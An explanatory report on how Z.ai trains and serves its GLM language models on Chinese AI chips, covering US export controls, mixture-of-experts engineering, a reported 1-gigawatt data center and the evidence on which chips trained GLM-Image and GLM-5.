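# Training and serving GLM models on Z.ai's data center of Chinese chips

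## What does it take to train and serve a GLM model without Nvidia chips?

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a Beijing company that develops GLM, a family of large language models. It grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University, still publishes with the university, and has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026. Most developers train and run such models on chips from the American company Nvidia. Z.ai also works with Chinese chips, meaning AI processors designed by Chinese companies such as Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads. On 20 July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Z.ai had completed a 1-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips. The site will both train and run GLM models, according to unnamed people cited in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026).

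### Why Z.ai cannot simply buy Nvidia's chips

US export law restricts Z.ai both because it is on the Commerce Department's Entity List and because it is in China. The list names organizations that US officials consider a risk to national security or foreign policy, and the department added Zhipu and nine related companies on 16 January 2025. These companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" through AI research, according to the rule in the Federal Register (2025). Anyone selling them an item covered by US export rules now needs a license, which officials presume they will deny. The requirement also covers resale from third countries and transfers inside China. Zhipu replied that the decision lacked a factual basis, as Cash reported in *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control* (2025).

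Other rules apply to every buyer in China. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips there, as Tang (2026) explains in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Since January 2026, however, officials have reviewed applications to sell the next tier down, Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips, case by case under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A chip qualifies for this review if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its "total processing performance" is below 21,000. That score is roughly the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each number it handles, and it is about 15,800 for the H200.

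Licensed sales of H200s to China are of little use to Z.ai, because it is on the Entity List. The exporter must certify that no end-user control prohibits the sale, and the buyer must keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese cloud company with licensed H200s would therefore seem to break its commitments if it rented them to Z.ai.

Few of these chips have reached buyers in China. US officials approved more than 879,000 AI chips for Chinese buyers out of 3.4 million requested, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), but the government's tables from May mark the approvals as "Approved, not shipped". EconoTimes's *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu among the buyers but does not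 mention Z.ai, though it does not give the full list. In July the responsible under secretary told Congress that "very few" H200s had shipped, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also restricts imports of the chips, and in August it let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, under its own import licenses, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

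Chinese companies have long been able to get around these limits by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, because controls on physical exports did not cover remote use. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this practice. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

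Z.ai may still have Nvidia hardware. Chips it bought before January 2025 still work, and Chinese cloud companies bought many while the sales were legal. But Z.ai lacks a dependable supply of new Nvidia chips.

### Mixture of experts

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters, which fill about 1.5 terabytes at the usual 16 bits each. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes eleven of them. Training takes far more memory, because each parameter also needs a gradient (the correction computed from the latest batch of text) and further data for the algorithm that applies it.

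GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, so it uses only 40 billion of its parameters, about 5%, on any one token. In most layers, a small router scores 256 sub-networks, called experts, for each token and passes the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations (one multiplication and one addition) per active parameter, so GLM-5 needs about 80 billion operations per token, while a model of the same size that used all its parameters would need 1.5 trillion.

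MoE layers save arithmetic but add communication between chips, so a cluster of Chinese chips needs a fast network as much as it needs fast chips. The experts do not fit on one chip, so engineers spread them over many, and a token's experts are usually on other chips. At every MoE layer, each chip must send its tokens to the chips that hold the right experts and then collect the results. Every chip may need to send data to every other, and the traffic changes from one batch to the next because the router's choices depend on the text. With two exchanges per layer, a single pass through GLM-5 involves around 150 exchanges, and training repeats them in reverse to compute the gradients. The developers reduced the model to 80 layers to limit this traffic, according to the GLM-5 Team's technical report *GLM-5* (2026).

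### Pretraining, and how to measure its speed

In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model reads trillions of tokens and learns to predict each from those before it. This takes thousands of chips several weeks. Some groups of chips hold identical copies of the model and read different text. Within a group, chips hold different layers and different experts. After each batch, the copies combine their gradients, and the next batch cannot start until they have all applied the same update, so one slow chip delays the whole cluster and a failed chip can stop it. Much of the engineering in the *GLM-5* report is meant to let chips communicate and compute at the same time. For example, they exchange the finished gradients for one part of the model while accumulating gradients for another.

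A chip's peak FLOPS is the number of floating-point operations it could perform per second if its arithmetic units never paused. The H200's peak is 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers. Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time fetching data, exchanging it and sitting idle. Model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, is the useful arithmetic performed in a run as a share of the peak. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six useful operations per active parameter per token, or 240 billion per token for GLM-5. If 10,000 chips with a peak of 400 trillion each train GLM-5 on 5 million tokens per second, they perform 1.2 quintillion useful operations per second. Their combined peak is 4 quintillion, so the MFU is 30%. A chip's data sheet gives only the peak, but MFU also depends on the software and the network, so two clusters with the same peak can take very different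 amounts of time to complete the same run.

### Reinforcement learning

Later in training, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug in a program, and a checker scores each attempt, called a rollout. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely. This stage, reinforcement learning (RL), combines generating rollouts, which is the same job as answering users, with updating the parameters, which resembles pretraining on a smaller scale.

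To train GLM-5 on tasks in which it acts as an agent over many steps, the developers generate rollouts on one set of chips and update the model on another. The first set runs continuously, generating more than 1,000 rollouts at a time. When enough have accumulated, they go to the second set, which trains on them and regularly sends new parameters back. The first set has to finish even the slowest rollouts quickly, because a single long one can delay a whole training step.

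The two sets of chips exchange far less data than the chips in a pretraining cluster, so in principle they could be of different makes. A company short of Nvidia chips could generate rollouts on Chinese chips and keep the Nvidia chips for the updates. But the training chips recompute the probability that the rollout chips gave each token, and the two values should agree. In GLM-5's RL on reasoning tasks, the developers dropped tokens whose two values differed by more than a factor of two. If the two sets of chips rounded differently or ran different software, the values would probably differ too much more often, and more of the data would be wasted.

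### Serving

Serving, or inference, means running the finished model to answer requests. The model first processes the prompt, a phase called prefill, and then produces the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. Both phases use the same parameters, but they put the most load on different parts of the chip.

During prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, so it can fetch a parameter from memory once and use it on thousands of tokens. Prefill speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. GLM-5 needs about 800 trillion operations to process a 10,000-token prompt, which would take an H200 nearly a second at peak speed.

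Decode, by contrast, is limited by memory bandwidth when the chip serves a single request. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip must read all 40 billion active parameters, 80 gigabytes at 16 bits, for every token. The H200 reads 4.8 terabytes per second from memory, so this takes about 17 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle almost all the time. This calculation ignores that GLM-5 does not fit on one H200, but the ratio stays the same when several chips share the work.

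The remedy is to decode for many users at once, so that each fetched parameter is used for many tokens. An H200 needs about 200 tokens per fetch to keep its arithmetic units busy. This is harder to reach with mixture of experts. If each token goes to 8 of the 256 experts, each expert processes only one token in 32 on average, and the operator needs over 6,000 simultaneous requests to give each expert 200. Operators therefore pool requests across many chips. For its rollouts, the GLM-5 Team spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Each request also has its own cache of intermediate results for all its earlier tokens, which the chip must still read even when requests are batched.

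A long prefill can interrupt decode for other requests on the same chips, so the team ran the two phases on separate hardware during RL. A company with several kinds of chip could also run prefill on the chips with the most compute and decode on those with the most memory bandwidth.

A chip's balance of arithmetic and bandwidth can affect the design of the model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek chose the number of attention heads in its V3 model to suit that balance in Nvidia's H800. (Attention relates each token to earlier ones, and heads are its parallel units.) The *GLM-5* report calls that choice inappropriate for other hardware. GLM-5 uses a third fewer heads and makes each one larger, which leaves the amount of arithmetic in training unchanged and reduces it in decode.

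### The software between a model and a chip

Nvidia has developed CUDA, its programming platform, since 2007, and most AI software is written for it. Replacing Nvidia's chips therefore means replacing or adapting software at every layer between the model and the hardware. Huawei's equivalent of CUDA for its Ascend chips is CANN.

| Layer | What it does | On Nvidia chips | On Huawei Ascend chips |
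|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes the model as a series of operations and works out gradients | PyTorch, built on CUDA's libraries | MindSpore, or PyTorch with Huawei's adapter |
| Inference engine | Groups requests into batches and manages their caches | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM | vLLM-Ascend, SGLang for Ascend, MindIE |
| Compiler | Turns program code into the chip's instructions | CUDA's nvcc; Triton | CANN's compilers |
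| Kernels | Carry out single operations, such as attention | cuBLAS, cuDNN, FlashAttention | CANN's operator libraries |
| Communication library | Moves data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |

The upper layers are the easiest to move. PyTorch code that multiplies two matrices isn't specific to Nvidia, and Huawei's adapter can direct it to a CANN kernel. The communication library is also mostly hidden from the people who write models, although combining gradients and sending tokens to experts both depend on its speed.

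Kernels are harder because programmers tune them to the memory sizes and arithmetic units of a particular chip. Ascend chips have separate units for matrices and vectors, and they differ enough from Nvidia chips that a CUDA kernel usually needs a rewrite. New model designs add to the work. GLM-5 uses a form of attention that DeepSeek introduced only in September 2025, in which a small component called the indexer picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens and the model ignores the rest. Each make of chip needs fast kernels for both the indexer and the attention over the tokens it picks.

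A fast kernel can still make training fail. During RL, the GLM-5 Team tried several kernels for the indexer's selection step, including a CUDA one whose output could vary between runs on the same input. With these kernels, the model's performance collapsed after a few training steps. Switching to a slower PyTorch function that always gave the same result solved the problem. Engineers who move a model to another chip also have to check for such faults, which a speed test won't reveal.

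There is also no single Chinese platform to move to. The *GLM-5* report lists seven makes of Chinese chip that the developers and the chip companies have adapted the model to run on: Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. Moore Threads has its own counterpart to CUDA, called MUSA, Cambricon has Neuware, and Hygon has DTK, which derives from the software of the American chip company AMD. A kernel tuned for one of these generally has to be reworked for another. Z.ai has bought a company that works on this problem, XCore Sigma, according to Chang. The company, a spin-off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, develops compilers, runtime systems and inference engines for chips from different makers.

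## What was reported about the data center, and how much of it is running?

Most of what is publicly known about the site comes from Bloomberg's report of 20 July 2026. The fullest retelling is *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese portal Phoenix. It reports that the 1-gigawatt site is finished and partly running, uses only Chinese chips, and is meant to help Z.ai develop GLM. It also reports that Z.ai has built or operates several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one job.

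Bloomberg cited one unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre*, Bloomberg did not name the chips, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

Two other newspapers also cited unnamed people. On the morning of 21 July, the Chinese financial paper STAR Market Daily reported both the data center and Z.ai's purchase of the software company XCore Sigma, according to a news brief, 钛媒体's *智谱AI落地1GW国产算力中心，同步完成对中科加禾的收购*. That evening Chang reported both events in the South China Morning Post and described XCore Sigma's software in nearly the same words, so the two papers probably relied on the same people or briefing. Their reports give some support to Bloomberg's, but if Bloomberg's source also worked for Z.ai, all three accounts come from the company.

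Z.ai did not immediately answer the South China Morning Post either. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), published on 31 August, does not mention a 1-gigawatt site, and the only significant event it lists since 30 June is a share sale. According to the announcement, Z.ai completed the XCore Sigma purchase in June, not on 21 July as STAR Market Daily had reported.

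Z.ai's shares closed 37% higher on 21 July on the news, after falling more than 40% in a week. Shareholders gained from the report, which is a reason to want confirmation but isn't evidence that the report is wrong.

### What the site is for

The accounts differ on the purpose of the data center. Bloomberg's source said it was for developing GLM, and The Standard's *Zhipu AIs stocks surge 40pc on its Chinese chip powered data center* says it was "mainly" for that. STAR Market Daily's sources mentioned large-scale training. Chang's sources said that Z.ai would both train and deploy its models there.

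These descriptions are compatible, because developing a model includes training it and an operator can switch chips between training and inference as demand changes. But none of the accounts names a model that Z.ai has trained at the site, and the chip counts reported since July are all for inference.

It is also unclear whether "only Chinese chips" describes equipment already in place. Most accounts use the phrase that way, but two describe a design or a plan. *Z.AI построила гигантский ИИ ЦОД исключительно на китайских ускорителях* (2026), from the Russian site ServerNews, reports that the site's design provides for Chinese chips only. *Z.ai建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (2026), from the Chinese financial website 中财网, reports that Z.ai plans to use only such chips. If much of the site is still empty, the phrase must partly describe a plan.

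### Where the 10,000-chip clusters are

Bloomberg's claim about the clusters may cover everything Z.ai runs, not just the new data center. 凤凰网科技 reports that Z.ai has built or operates several such clusters, but doesn't say where they are. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) reports that Z.ai "also operates" the clusters, which suggests that they are separate from the site. ServerNews likewise reports that Z.ai already owned several clusters when the site opened.

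中财网 is the only outlet to give a chip count for the site itself. It reports at least 10,000 Chinese chips installed so far but cites no source. The number may well come from misreading Bloomberg's sentence about the clusters, since the article mentions those separately, also with 10,000 chips each.

The make of the chips in the clusters is also uncertain. 凤凰网科技 does not specify the make. The Next Web states that none of the chips are Nvidia's, and James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, has "zero Nvidia silicon" in the headline. If the clusters are at the new site, this follows from the claim that the site uses only Chinese chips. Clusters elsewhere could contain Nvidia chips that Z.ai bought or rented earlier.

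### How many chips 1 gigawatt can power

Each chip needs electricity for itself and for its share of the server, the network and the cooling. A data center in Inner Mongolia that probably uses Huawei's Ascend 910C gives a realistic figure. The research organization Epoch AI estimates in *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) that the site's computing equipment has 221 megawatts of power and the computing capacity of about 123,000 Nvidia H100s. It based the estimate on satellite images, the site's cooling equipment and data on the chips.

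That is 1.8 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. A 910C peaks at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly 79% of the H100's peak. If Epoch AI converted the chips by peak speed, the site has about 156,000 of these chips, and each accounts for 1.4 kilowatts. Cooling and power-supply losses typically add 10% to 40%, bringing the total to between 1.5 and 2 kilowatts per chip.

A second site is less efficient. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists its power capacity as 170 megawatts for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. The site also contains older Ascend 910B chips, which do less work per watt.

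At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, the range for the 910C, 1 gigawatt powers about 500,000 to 670,000 chips. A cluster of 10,000 draws 15 to 20 megawatts, at most 2% of the site's capacity. Nobody has said that Z.ai uses the 910C there. Many other Chinese chips are smaller and draw less power, so the site could power more of them, and a cluster of the same size would use a smaller share of its capacity.

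A gigawatt would be remarkable for a company of Z.ai's size. The Inner Mongolia site, whose chips may belong to the much larger ByteDance, has less than a quarter of that power for its computing equipment. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 700 megawatts in the third quarter of 2027, which would be close to 1 gigawatt with cooling. If Z.ai's data center had been full of working chips in July 2026, Z.ai would have reached that scale more than a year before the Inner Mongolia site is expected to.

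### The chip counts since July

Two larger chip counts appeared in August. TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, reported that Z.ai had newly activated more than 50,000 Chinese chips to meet demand for inference. On 31 August, Z.ai wrote in its interim results that it had achieved large-scale inference "across a cluster of over 100,000 domestic chips". Neither Z.ai nor TechNode gave the chips' location. The table compares both counts with the site's capacity, assuming all the chips are there.

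| Date in 2026 | Source | Chips | Power at 1.5–2 kW per chip | Share of 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | 中财网, no source given | At least 10,000 installed at the site | 15–20 MW | 2% |
| 21 July | 凤凰网科技, from Bloomberg | Several clusters of more than 10,000 (here, three to five) | 45–100 MW | 5–10% |
| 12 August | TechNode, from LatePost | More than 50,000 newly activated | 75–100 MW | 8–10% |
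| 31 August | Z.ai's interim results | More than 100,000 used for inference | 150–200 MW | 15–20% |

The figures are consistent if Z.ai had about 50,000 Chinese chips in several clusters in July and added another 50,000 by mid-August. But the July clusters may have included chips used for training, which the August figure leaves out, and some of the 50,000 new chips may already have been counted in July.

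The 100,000 chips are probably not one cluster in the strict sense. Unlike the chips in a training run, chips that serve different users don't need to exchange data, so an operator can run many copies of a model in several cities, each on a few dozen or a few hundred chips. Z.ai may be using the word "cluster" for chips at many sites. 东方财富网's *期内亏损收窄 智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争* (2026), an article from the business news outlet Yicai, says only that Z.ai has reached inference on the scale of 100,000 Chinese chips.

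Z.ai's traffic makes a number of this size plausible. In August it released GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with 18 billion active parameters, after testing it anonymously on two public platforms. During the test, the model processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days, or about 120 million per second. At two operations per active parameter for each token, this takes 4.3 quintillion operations per second, the combined peak of about 5,500 Ascend 910Cs. Chips that serve users run far below their peak. At a tenth of peak, the test would have needed about 55,000 chips.

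The true number was probably lower, because coding agents resend much of the same text with each request, and the service can reuse earlier results. But Z.ai was also serving its other models, and an operator needs spare chips for the busiest hours. So the traffic is consistent with 100,000 chips but could have run on fewer.

A shortage also appears to have eased. According to TechNode, Z.ai had restricted sales of its Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, and reopened them on 31 July after raising the price. New capacity would explain the reopening, although the higher price must have reduced demand.

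A chip count is a poor measure of computing capacity. A hundred thousand 910Cs have the combined peak of 79,000 H100s, but the same number of chips with a third of the H100's speed would match only 33,000. According to 东方财富网, Z.ai's board secretary, Xiao Lei, said on the results call that adding up chips does not show how much computing is available. He said Z.ai looks at how much computing it has installed, can schedule reliably, can keep running for long periods and turns into useful tokens. He did not give a number for this "effective" capacity.

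### What "partly operating" can mean

Nobody has published how much of the site is running. The public evidence supports about a fifth at most, because the 100,000 chips in the interim results would draw only 150 to 200 megawatts even if all of them were at the new data center. Z.ai may have more than 100,000 chips, since that figure is a minimum and covers only inference. But it would need at least another 400,000 to fill the site, and no source suggests that it has them.

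If the older clusters are elsewhere, a smaller share of the site is running. The 50,000 chips activated by mid-August would take up a tenth of it at most. These chips are the most likely to be at the new data center because Z.ai switched them on around the time Bloomberg reported that the site was starting up, but this is a guess. In July, "partly operating" could have meant that a single cluster was running, using 2% of the capacity.

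A data center can be complete but mostly empty, because builders finish the halls, grid connection and cooling first, and the operator then installs servers as they arrive and demand grows. The "1 gigawatt" in the July report is therefore most likely the power the site can eventually supply.

### Location, owner and chip supplier

Nothing published by early December 2026 appears to identify the site's location, its owner or the maker of its chips. Huawei is the obvious candidate as supplier because it is China's leading designer of AI chips, but GLM-5 runs on chips from seven Chinese makers, and Z.ai could have used a mix. If the location were known, outsiders could estimate how much of the site is in use from satellite images of its cooling equipment, as Epoch AI does for the two data centers in Inner Mongolia.

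Z.ai's accounts are better evidence of who owns the data center, and they suggest that Z.ai does not. On 30 June, three weeks before Bloomberg reported the site complete, Z.ai's property, plant and equipment was worth 855 million yuan (about $127 million) in total, including any buildings under construction. About 360 million yuan of that came from buying one company in May, Beijing Hongzuan, which owned little else.

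A 1-gigawatt data center costs far more. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the 221-megawatt VNET site at $8.4 billion, which seems to include the chips. At the same rate, a full gigawatt, including cooling, would cost around $30 billion. That is about a tenth of the $295 billion or so that China plans to spend on data centers nationwide over five years, according to 凤凰网科技. Even one cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs would cost about $540 million, more than four times the value of Z.ai's property and equipment.

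Z.ai raised about $4 billion in its July share sale, enough for some 75,000 such chips. But it reported no outstanding capital commitments on 30 June, meaning it had no signed contracts for large equipment purchases still to come. On 31 August it had "no specific future plans for the acquisition of material capital assets".

The rest of the accounts look like those of a company that rents its computing. Z.ai lists its reliance on third parties for computing resources among its main risks. Prepayments for computing services and other items rose from 116 million yuan at the end of 2025 to 1.24 billion six months later, and the amount Z.ai owed for computing services nearly doubled to 1.43 billion. If a cloud company, a telecom operator or a local government owns the data center and Z.ai pays to use it, the site would not appear among Z.ai's assets. A long lease would normally show up as a liability,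 but Z.ai's lease liabilities fell to 379 million yuan in the same period. However, these figures would not include a lease that started after 30 June or most contracts for computing as a service.

This conflicts somewhat with Xiao's statement to investors that Z.ai gets computing from its own clusters, as well as from leased capacity and purchased services. The clusters that Z.ai legally owned in June must have been small, unless another company holds them on its behalf. Xiao may also have meant clusters that a supplier owns but reserves for Z.ai. Similarly, Bloomberg's source, who said that Z.ai had "completed" the data center, could have been describing a project that Z.ai planned and a partner paid for.

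### Z.ai's remaining Nvidia chips

The July report describes one site without Nvidia chips, but Z.ai almost certainly still used some elsewhere in mid-2026. In its interim results, Z.ai calls Chinese chips "a primary inference compute resource", which doesn't rule out other chips. It also writes that it first served very heavy real-world traffic entirely from a cluster of Chinese chips with GLM-5.3-Flash. That model came out in August, so Z.ai must have served at least part of its earlier heavy traffic on foreign chips, most likely Nvidia's.

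The GLM-5 Team also used Nvidia chips during development, since it tried a CUDA kernel in reinforcement learning. Xiao said that Z.ai uses its mix of owned, leased and purchased computing for every stage from pretraining to inference, but he did not break it down by make of chip.

No public source gives the number or location of the Nvidia chips that Z.ai owns or rents. Z.ai probably acquired any that it owns before it was added to the Entity List. Rented chips are harder to trace because they appear in Z.ai's accounts only as fees for computing services. If some of the rented chips are outside China, the November rule on remote access may already have cut Z.ai off from them, which would make it more dependent on Chinese chips than when Bloomberg published its report.

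## Which GLM models were trained on Chinese chips?

The image generator GLM-Image is the only GLM model released in 2026 that Z.ai says it trained on Chinese chips. Z.ai has not disclosed which chips it used to train GLM-5 or any later model, but the technical evidence suggests that it trained GLM-5 at least partly on Nvidia chips.

### GLM-Image

Z.ai and Huawei released GLM-Image on 14 January 2026. Z.ai used Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers and MindSpore framework for every step from preparing the data to training the model, according to TMTPost's *Zhupu, Huawei Open China’s First SOTA Multimodal Model Trained on Domestic Chip* (2026). Each server holds eight Ascend 910B chips, the generation before the 910C.

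GLM-Image consists of a generator with 9 billion parameters and a decoder with 7 billion. The generator works like a language model, except that its tokens stand for pieces of an image. It produces about 256 tokens that set the layout, followed by one to four thousand that fill in the picture. The decoder turns these tokens into pixels by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

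Z.ai made the generator by taking the parameters of GLM-4-9B, an older language model of its own, and training them further on images. Z.ai hasn't said which chips it used to train GLM-4-9B, but the first version dates from 2024, when the company could still buy Nvidia chips, so it probably used those. The claim that the model was "trained entirely" on Ascend is therefore true of the steps that turned GLM-4-9B into an image model, but probably not of the earlier language training. That training was substantial, at about 10 trillion tokens according to Z.ai's 2024 report on the GLM-4 family, or roughly 5.4 × 10²³ operations at six per parameter per token.

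In its announcement, Z.ai described three techniques for keeping the Ascend chips busy:

- **Overlapped dispatch.** The server's ordinary processor tells the AI chip which operation to run next. If it prepares these instructions one at a time, the chip has to wait, so Z.ai split the preparation into stages that overlap.
- **Parallel streams.** The chips exchange gradients and image data while they compute, instead of stopping for each exchange.
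- **Fused kernels.** One kernel does the work of several small ones, for example in the step that updates the parameters, so the chip makes fewer trips to memory.

Z.ai did not publish the length of the training run, its MFU, its cost or the number of chips, which could have been anywhere from a hundred to several thousand.

Z.ai's claim is fairly strong evidence, because the company named the server and the framework, and Huawei took part in the release. But both companies benefit from the claim, and outsiders can't verify it, because they can't tell from a model's published parameters which chips computed them.

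But GLM-Image is a poor test of whether Z.ai could train GLM-5 the same way. With a standard training algorithm, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes, including its gradient and the algorithm's own data. GLM-Image's 9-billion-parameter generator therefore needs about 144 gigabytes, which fits on three Ascend 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each. GLM-5 would need about 12 terabytes, or 186 of these chips, before counting any intermediate results. The generator also has no experts, so training it doesn't require the all-to-all exchanges between chips that a mixture-of-experts model needs at nearly every layer.

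Some coverage overstated Z.ai's claim. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* (2026) calls GLM-Image "China's first fully domestically-trained AI model", but Huawei had already trained a language model with 718 billion parameters on Ascend chips in 2025. The article also quotes benchmark scores for GLM-4.7, a language model from December 2025, in a passage about training on Chinese hardware, although Z.ai's statement covered only GLM-Image.

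### How Z.ai trained GLM-5

GLM-5 followed in February. Z.ai trained its base model on 28.5 trillion tokens and then put it through several further stages, which the *GLM-5* report describes.

| Stage | Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 27 trillion tokens | General language, code and reasoning |
| Mid-training | 1 trillion tokens in texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then 500 billion in texts of up to 128,000 and 50 billion in texts of up to 200,000 | Long documents, whole software projects and agent tasks |
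| Switch to sparse attention | About 23 billion tokens | Learning to pick out the earlier tokens that matter |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example conversations, solutions and agent sessions | Answering requests and using tools |
| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, science and code; then software, terminal and search tasks; then general requests | Solving problems reliably, including over many steps |
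| Distillation | The model's own answers, compared with those its earlier versions would favor | Recovering skills lost in the previous stages |

Pretraining accounts for about 95% of the base model's training tokens, so the chips used for pretraining matter most to this question. At 240 billion operations per token, training the base model took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly 13 times as many as GLM-4-9B. A cluster that processes 5 million tokens per second, like the 10,000-chip example in the first section, would need 66 days to train the base model.

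The team did not publish how much computing it used for reinforcement learning. It built more than 10,000 software tasks for this stage, each with tests that check whether the model's change to a program works. In the reasoning phase, the model attempted each mathematics or coding problem 32 times, and the team scored the attempts against one another.

### The chips behind GLM-5

In the chapters on training, the GLM-5 Team explains how it spread the model over many chips, moved intermediate results to the servers' main memory and overlapped communication with computation. It does not name the chips or say how many it used. The team calls them GPUs throughout, but this is only weak evidence that they were Nvidia's, because it also uses the term for Chinese chips, as in "Chinese GPU ecosystems". The term is also slight evidence against Huawei's Ascend chips, which the team calls NPUs, as Huawei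 does.

There is better evidence about the chips used for reinforcement learning. The team tried a CUDA kernel at this stage and generated the rollouts in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Nvidia's H-series chips compute in FP8 directly, but the Ascend 910B and 910C do not, and the team used 8-bit and 4-bit integers when it adapted GLM-5 to run on Ascend. A few other Chinese chips support FP8, including Moore Threads' S5000. So the rollouts very probably did not run on Ascend and most likely ran on Nvidia chips.

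There is no comparable clue about pretraining. Z.ai could have pretrained the model on one make of chip and continued training on another, but it would have had to check that both gave the same results. Using Nvidia chips throughout would have been simpler.

The report describes adapting GLM-5 to Chinese chips for serving, which readers could mistake for training. The team writes that the model is "full-stack adapted" to seven makes of Chinese chip, "from underlying kernels to upper-level inference frameworks". In the worked example, on Ascend, the team compressed the finished model to fit on one server, wrote faster kernels for attention and tuned two inference engines. To train GLM-5 on Ascend, they would also have needed kernels that compute gradients and software that divides the training work among thousands of chips. The report describes neither for any Chinese chip.

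After GLM-5's release, some websites reported that Z.ai had trained it entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore. The technical report doesn't support this. The websites may have confused GLM-5 with GLM-Image, since the same chips and framework appeared in Z.ai's announcement of that model a month earlier.

Z.ai's silence also counts against the claim. The company advertised its use of Chinese chips for an image model with 16 billion parameters, and training GLM-5 on them would have been a far greater achievement. Other Chinese developers have publicized such work. Meituan's trillion-parameter model received press coverage in April 2026 for relying on a cluster of Chinese chips throughout, and in November TechNode reported that Alibaba was training its next Qwen model on its own chips.

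A company on the Entity List has reasons not to disclose its hardware. If it names Nvidia chips, US officials may ask how it got them, and in 2025 they warned that using Ascend chips could also violate export rules. But Z.ai named Ascend for GLM-Image despite that warning. Z.ai most likely trained GLM-5 mainly on Nvidia chips, though this is more certain for the reinforcement learning than for the pretraining.

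### GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai reused its existing base model for the next three versions, GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, with different mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Tang Jie, its founder, told investors on 31 August that the company finished training the base of about 745 billion parameters in January and decided then to use it for more than half a year, according to 每经网's *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑* (2026).

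The large pretraining run behind all four models therefore ended six months before Bloomberg reported that the 1-gigawatt data center was complete. The run can't have taken place there unless part of the site opened much earlier.

Investors had complained that Z.ai only did "post-training", the stages after the base model is finished. Tang replied that this was a deliberate choice. He said Chinese developers typically have 30 to 50 trillion tokens of training data, and that a larger base model brings limited gains with that amount. He also mentioned limited computing power. A company with a full gigawatt of chips ready for training would have had less reason to save computing power, so his answer is consistent with the data center still being mostly empty in August.

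None of the three releases came with a statement about training chips that has become public:

- **GLM-5.1** came out in the spring. On the August call, Z.ai's managers discussed it only as one of the models built on the January base.
- **GLM-5.2** came out on 17 June. Z.ai advertised that it ran on Chinese chips from the day of release, according to 东方财富网's *智谱上线并开源GLM-5.2，适配华为昇腾、摩尔线程、沐曦等国产算力平台* (2026), whose headline lists Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads and MetaX. As with GLM-5, this is about running the finished model.
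- **GLM-5.3** followed in August with the same architecture as GLM-5.2 and more reinforcement learning. Z.ai trained it in simulated developer workstations, where AI agents set up the programming tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026).

ChinaTechNews gives GLM-5.3's size as 753 billion parameters, slightly more than Tang's figure for the base. The difference probably comes from whether the count includes an extra layer that predicts several tokens ahead.

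GLM-5.3 is the first of these models for which Z.ai could have used large numbers of Chinese chips in training without pretraining on them. Z.ai had activated Chinese chips for inference by mid-August and could have generated rollouts on some of them. It has neither confirmed nor denied doing this.

*GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), Z.ai's report on a related model that also handles images, likewise doesn't give the make of the training chips. It describes the training system in detail, down to a saving of about 7 gigabytes of GPU memory used for communication, but refers to the chips there only as "GPUs".

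### GLM-5.3-Flash

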